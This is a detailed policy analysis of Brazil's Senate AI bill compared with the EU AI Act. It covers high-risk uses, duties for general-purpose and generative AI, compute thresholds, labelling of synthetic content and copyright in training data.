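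Article 18 divides the governance duties between the developer and the deployer. The developer tests the system for safety, keeps records of how it operates and gives the deployer the information needed to use it properly. The deployer documents how it uses the system and the degree of human supervision, and checks the results for accuracy and discrimination. Both must take measures against discriminatory bias when the system's use creates that risk. The article requires only "reasonable efforts", and sector regulators can relax or waive the detailed obligations.

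The algorithmic impact assessment must cover a system's risks and benefits, and how well the measures to reduce harm work. Developers must share it with the sector regulator. Under the bill, the ANPD and the sector regulators would together build a public database of high-risk AI, and a sector can also keep its own. Public bodies must stop using a high-risk system if the assessment finds risks that they can neither eliminate nor substantially reduce.

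### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for a job and buys a tool that scores each CV. Its recruiters read only the 100 with the highest scores. The tool learned from records of past hires, so it is an AI system, and Article 14 lists candidate screening as a high-risk use. The vendor could not claim the exemption on the ground that recruiters make the final choice, because the score influences who gets an interview. A program that only converted CVs into a common format would probably be exempt.

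The vendor must test the tool and do an impact assessment. The retailer must monitor how the tool treats different groups of applicants. As drafted, however, Articles 18 and 25 attach these duties to companies that place a system on the market, and a retailer that only uses the tool does not do that. A literal reading would leave most deployers with no duties under Article 18, so a court would probably reject it.

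If one of the 1,900 people whose applications nobody read asks why she was rejected, the retailer must tell her what counted against her, perhaps a 14-month gap in employment. It does not have to reveal the exact formula. If the gap was maternity leave, she can contest the score as discriminatory and ask for a person to review it. The reviewer does not have to offer her an interview, and the bill does not require the retailer to keep the vacancy open in the meantime. If the retailer refuses to respond, she can complain to the regulator or go to court, alone or as part of a collective action.

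The retailer might instead paste the CVs into a general chatbot. Article 18 treats a deployer that changes a system's purpose as its developer, so the retailer could take on the vendor's duties. Three senators tried to remove this rule for cases where only the purpose changes. Gomes kept it because a new purpose can change the level of risk by itself.

Costa proposed an amendment to expressly guarantee human review for workers disciplined or dismissed by an algorithm. Gomes rejected it, but Article 14 covers decisions to end a working relationship, and many of these workers would therefore have the right to a review anyway.

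### How the lists compare with the EU's

The EU AI Act puts its bans in Article 5. Article 6 and Annex III define high-risk uses, and Article 6 also covers AI in products such as medical devices. The lists overlap heavily, but they differ on several uses:

| Use | Senate text | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social scoring by companies | Not banned | Banned if it leads to unjustified or unrelated detrimental treatment |
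| Emotion recognition | High risk | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; high risk elsewhere |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases | Not listed | Banned |
| Credit scoring of individuals | Not named; may count as an essential service | High risk, except for fraud detection |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned outside national defence | No specific ban; military, defence and national security uses are outside the Act |

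The EU's bans on manipulation and exploitation cover a system's effect as well as its objective, so the betting company would find it harder to defend itself in Europe by citing its motives. But these bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. In 2026 the EU amended its law to also ban AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brazilian list has no equivalent ban for intimate images of adults.

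The EU ban on face recognition applies only to law enforcement, but its exceptions are narrower than the Brazilian bill's. Police can use the technology to look for suspects only in connection with listed serious crimes. They normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority for each use, and an ordinary arrest warrant would not be enough.

The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks never applies to a system that profiles individuals, and a company that relies on it must document why. The Senate text has neither limit, but it does give the rejected applicant a right to human review. The EU AI Act gives her a right to an explanation but not to human review, which she would have to seek under EU data protection law. That law generally guarantees it only for decisions made solely by automated means.

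Coalizão Direitos na Rede wants credit scoring put back on the high-risk list because people often need credit to exercise other rights. This would bring Brazil closer to the EU's rules. The coalition also wants to ban emotion recognition in public and semi-open spaces, except for supervised therapeutic use with informed consent. That ban would go further than the EU's rules in some places.

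## General-purpose and generative AI, and the labelling of its output

A company that builds a general chatbot cannot know whether people will use it to plan holidays or to screen job applicants, so a list of high-risk uses is poorly suited to regulating it. The Senate text therefore has separate rules for general-purpose and generative AI, most of which apply before the developer releases the product. It also has rules on labelling their output.

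### The three definitions

Article 4 of the Federal Senate's revised text defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases. The system can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not train it for, and other companies can build it into their products. The article defines generative AI as a model specifically intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. It defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of "a general-purpose and generative AI system" that significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights.

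One of these terms describes a system and another a model. A model is the trained network, essentially a large file of numbers. A system is the product built around it, with an interface, instructions and filters. Because the bill defines developers as those who build systems, a company that only publishes a model's weights could argue that it is not a developer. A court would probably reject this argument, because Article 30 covers systems supplied as stand-alone models. The EU AI Act avoids the problem by defining general-purpose models and systems separately and placing its main duties on whoever provides the model.

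The phrase "general-purpose and generative" is also ambiguous, because it could mean systems that are both or systems that are either. A large chatbot is both, but a program that only composes music is generative and not general-purpose. The definition of systemic risk seems to require both. The drafting history suggests that either is enough, because Gomes accepted an amendment from Senator Alessandro Vieira to add generative AI to duties that had covered only general-purpose systems.

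### What developers must do

In the draft that Gomes presented on 3 December 2024, a week before the Senate vote, Articles 29 to 33 place these duties on developers, and the duties increase with the risk.

Under Article 29, every developer of general-purpose or generative AI must carry out the preliminary assessment that is optional for other systems. The developer must estimate the system's level of risk, including any systemic risk, and take account of the uses it can reasonably expect. The maker of a general chatbot can expect some recruiters to paste CVs into it, so its assessment would have to cover hiring. It is unclear whether one foreseeable high-risk use would make the whole chatbot high risk.

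Article 31 applies to all generative AI. Before a commercial release, the developer must take measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, freedom of expression and access to information. The 3 December draft also listed information integrity, a phrase that senators disputed in the criteria for high-risk uses. Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the article, but Gomes kept it. Regulators can demand proof of the measures, but only in a specific administrative proceeding.

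The longest list of duties, in Article 30, is for systems with systemic risk. Before a commercial release, the developer must:

- describe the model
- document its tests and analyses for finding and managing reasonably foreseeable risks, as far as this is appropriate and technically feasible
- document the risks that remain after development and that it cannot mitigate
- use only data that it collected and processed lawfully, under proper data governance
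- publish a summary of the training data
- design the system to reduce energy use, resource use and waste
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for the companies that build on the system, distribute it or use it

Most of these duties concern paperwork. Article 30 does not prescribe a particular test, and a developer that has documented a serious remaining risk may still release the system. To intervene, the regulator would have to use its general powers, which include preventive measures when it has good reason to fear irreparable harm.

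The regulator may also have trouble finding out about the risk. Developers do not have to send it their documentation or notify it of a release. Gomes's July 2024 draft required them to keep technical documentation available to the regulator for five years after release, but the December draft does not.

Article 32 covers companies that build on someone else's model, usually through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model's developer must cooperate with these companies to reduce risks for as long as it provides and supports the service. For example, if an update made the model behind a school-tutoring app give children dangerous advice, the developer would have to help the app's maker reduce the risk. In December, Gomes limited this duty to the extent of the developer's participation, which gives a large developer some room to blame the app.

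Under Article 33, the ANPD and the other members of the SIA can simplify or waive any of these duties depending on the risk and the state of the technology. The ANPD can also approve codes of conduct, and developers can use codes of good practice to show that they comply with Article 30.

### How the EU decides which models pose systemic risk

Much of Article 30 closely resembles a proposal that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 for what it called foundation models. That proposal covered every such model, with no compute threshold. EU legislators later replaced it with two levels of duties separated by a compute threshold.

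Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations by a computer). The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users.

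Neither the definition in the Senate text nor Gomes's draft of Articles 29 to 33 contains a compute or capability threshold. The duties that follow from systemic risk differ too:

| Subject | Brazil's bill | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to the regulator | None | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it |
| Testing | Document the tests carried out | Evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing |
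| Serious incidents | Report once the sector regulator has set a deadline and criteria | Report without undue delay |
| Security of the model | General duty to keep systems secure | Specific duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Energy | Design to reduce consumption | Document consumption |

In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make a model do harmful things, such as helping to write malicious code. Article 30 would not clearly require a Brazilian developer to run such tests, though the developer might do so anyway.

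EU developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. For the most advanced models, the code addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Brazil's definition mentions only fundamental rights. A regulator worried about biological weapons could rely on the right to life, but the Chamber could remove any doubt about its authority by adding public safety to the definition.

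### A frontier model and a small Portuguese one

A common estimate of the compute used to train a language model is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that it trains on. Training a frontier model with 500 billion such parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, or 12 times the EU threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission. In Brazil, the developer would have to reach the same conclusion by judgement, but it could hardly deny that a model with millions of users might significantly affect fundamental rights.

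Suppose a startup in Recife takes an open model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trains it further on 10 billion tokens of Portuguese. It offers the result to city governments to answer questions about welfare benefits. Training the original model took about 8.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold. The startup's fine-tuning added about 4.2 × 10^20, or 0.5% of that. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The startup would therefore have no duties as a model provider in the EU, although its product could still be high risk.

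The startup's position in Brazil is less clear. Under Article 18, a deployer can also become a developer by substantially modifying a system, and fine-tuning might count as a substantial modification. The startup would then have to assess the system, mitigate its risks and decide whether any risk was systemic. Wrong answers about benefits could deprive people of social rights, and the definition of systemic risk does not require harm on any particular scale. A cautious lawyer might advise the startup to comply with Article 30, but another might argue that its risks are not "systemic" and that it need not comply.

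### An open standard or a number

The argument for Brazil's open standard is that it won't become outdated as a fixed compute threshold can. A compute threshold measures the computation used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training. Newer models also gain ability by doing more computation when they answer, which the threshold doesn't count. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 floating-point operations in 2023, only a handful of models had reached that level, but dozens have since. An open standard can also cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous, without Congress having to amend the law.

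The argument for a numerical compute threshold is that firms can tell whether it covers them. A developer can estimate its compute before it buys any chips, and a regulator can check the figure afterwards. Under the Brazilian standard, the developer first judges whether its own product poses systemic risk, and it has a commercial reason to find none. The ANPD could reclassify the system, but developers have no duty to notify the authority, so it might not know which systems to examine.

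The EU's combination seems better than either approach alone, because the compute threshold creates only a presumption and the Commission can change it without a new law. Brazil could adopt part of this approach through regulation. The ANPD could use Article 33 to waive the Article 30 duties for models below a certain compute threshold unless they had many users, which would reassure the Recife startup. But the power to waive duties would not let the ANPD require notification from developers of models above the threshold, so Congress would have to add that power.

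### Attempts to narrow the duties, and open-source models

Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira proposed four amendments to confine the duties for general-purpose and generative AI to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected them because, in his view, the text already made clear that the duties applied to systems with systemic risk. Article 30 does contain that limit, but Articles 29 and 31 do not. The senators had a point about small developers, since a firm that sells an AI tool for designing greeting cards would have to do an assessment and mitigate risks. But their wording could also have exempted a conversational chatbot with millions of users from every duty in these articles, because conversation is not on the high-risk list.

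Article 30 gives open-source developers no general exemption. It applies whether a company sells a system as a service or gives it away under a free and open-source licence, but its duties arise only before a release "for commercial purposes". A university that publishes a model for other researchers would probably not have these duties, but a company that gives its model away to attract customers to its cloud service probably would.

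The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Their developers must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Brazil and the EU therefore treat open-source models with systemic risk similarly. This is reasonable because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

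### Knowing that one is dealing with AI

Article 5 gives people the right to know that they are interacting with an AI system, whatever its level of risk. The information must be free and easy to understand, and must use standardised icons or symbols, although companies can add other formats. A phone call to a customer that uses a synthetic voice would need another format, such as a spoken notice. Systems meant for children, older people or other vulnerable groups must use language suited to their age and understanding. The only exception is for systems dedicated solely to cybersecurity and cyberdefence.

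ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (2025), a table of duties from a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, lists the icon requirement as a duty of developers, distributors and deployers. For a bank's chatbot, the simplest arrangement would be for the developer to build in the icon and the bank to leave it on. The EU places the equivalent duty on the provider, and waives it where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Brazil's rule has no such exception, so it is simpler to apply but may require icons where the use of AI is already obvious.

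Senator Nelsinho Trad also wanted the bill to regulate what he called interactive AI. Gomes thought the subject needed wider debate and instead added a clause requiring the SIA to periodically study whether the law needs updating.

### The identifier in synthetic content

Under Article 19 of the Senate text, a system that generates synthetic content must include an identifier in it. The identifier lets people verify whether the content is authentic, or where it came from and how it has changed. How this requirement applies depends on the context, the state of the technology and later regulation.

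Developers can add an identifier in two main ways. One is to attach a signed record to the file, showing which tool made it and what edits followed. A screenshot doesn't keep this record, and many platforms remove it when people upload a file. The other is to hide a watermark in the content itself, by slightly changing an image's pixels or steering a language model towards word choices that a detector can count. A watermark can survive copying, but heavy editing or paraphrasing weakens it, and a short text has too few words for a reliable one.

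To make compliance cheaper, the bill requires the ANPD to provide a software library for adding identifiers, ideally using a widely recognised international standard. Small developers would then not have to invent their own method.

A court would probably apply Article 19 to all image and video generators, because its text isn't limited to high-risk systems and few of these generators are high risk. But the article is in the section on high-risk systems, so a developer might argue that it covers only those. It is also unclear whether viewers must be able to see the label. Article 19 lets artistic works carry their notice in the credits or metadata (information stored with the file). If that is the lighter rule, ordinary content presumably needs a more visible label.

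Article 50 of the EU AI Act is clearer about who must do what. Providers of generators must mark their output in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must tell the public when an image, audio clip or video is a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake of existing people, places or events. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU gave generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Brazil's identifier rule would start later, with the high-risk duties.

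### A film scene and a fake political video

The bill allows a film director who uses AI to make a 60-year-old actor look 25 to put the notice in the credits or metadata, because a label across the picture would spoil the scene. This applies only if the scene does not risk spreading false information. Under Article 66, the director must still respect the actor's rights over his image and voice.

Suppose a campaign worker generates a video of a rival candidate admitting to taking a bribe and sends it to voters' phones. The lighter rule does not apply, because the video is meant to deceive. Article 19 requires an identifier, but the worker can remove it or use a generator that never added one. The article does not clearly require the worker to tell viewers that the video is fake, whereas Article 50 of the EU AI Act would require this of anyone acting in a professional capacity. The bill also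 does not oblige platforms to take the video down.

Election law does more to regulate the worker and the platform directly, but it covers only election campaigns. According to Gomes's committee report of June 2024, Brazil's electoral court adopted rules that February for the year's municipal elections. The rules banned deepfakes and required an explicit notice when election advertising used AI. Platforms could be held responsible if they did not immediately remove unlawful content.

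Satire falls between the two cases. A comedian's fake clip of a minister speaking is artistic, but someone could pass off a ten-second excerpt as real. The EU rule mentions satire expressly. Under the Brazilian wording, the comedian would have to judge whether the clip risked spreading false information, and might add a visible label to be safe.

Article 20 requires public authorities to work with companies, civil society and researchers on ways to detect and label synthetic content and to trace the origin of digital content. It sets no deadline or budget. The work matters because a video without a label may still be synthetic. One useful approach is to authenticate genuine recordings, for example with cameras that sign each file, so that a newspaper can prove its footage is real.

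### Copyright in training data

Under Article 62, a developer that uses copyrighted works must publish a summary of them, subject to trade secrets. In the 3 December draft, research institutions, museums, archives, libraries and educational bodies can use works for AI research and development without permission if they have lawful access and no commercial aim. Rights holders can refuse other uses, and developers that use their works must pay them. The payment depends partly on the developer's size and on how far the AI's output competes with the originals. Foreign rights holders living abroad are paid only if their country gives Brazilians equivalent protection. The EU also requires a summary and respect for rights holders' refusals, but its AI Act creates no right to payment. Rights holders can object that trade secrecy may leave the summary too vague to prove that a developer used a particular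 song. They can also object that a refusal after training entitles them to damages but does not remove the song from the model. Developers can object that nobody can reliably measure one work's contribution among billions, and that the duty to pay may push training abroad. Marcos Rogério proposed dropping copyright from the bill, arguing that it was too complex for a general law on AI, but Gomes kept it. Gomes had argued in July 2024 that protecting the creative industries encourages responsible innovation.
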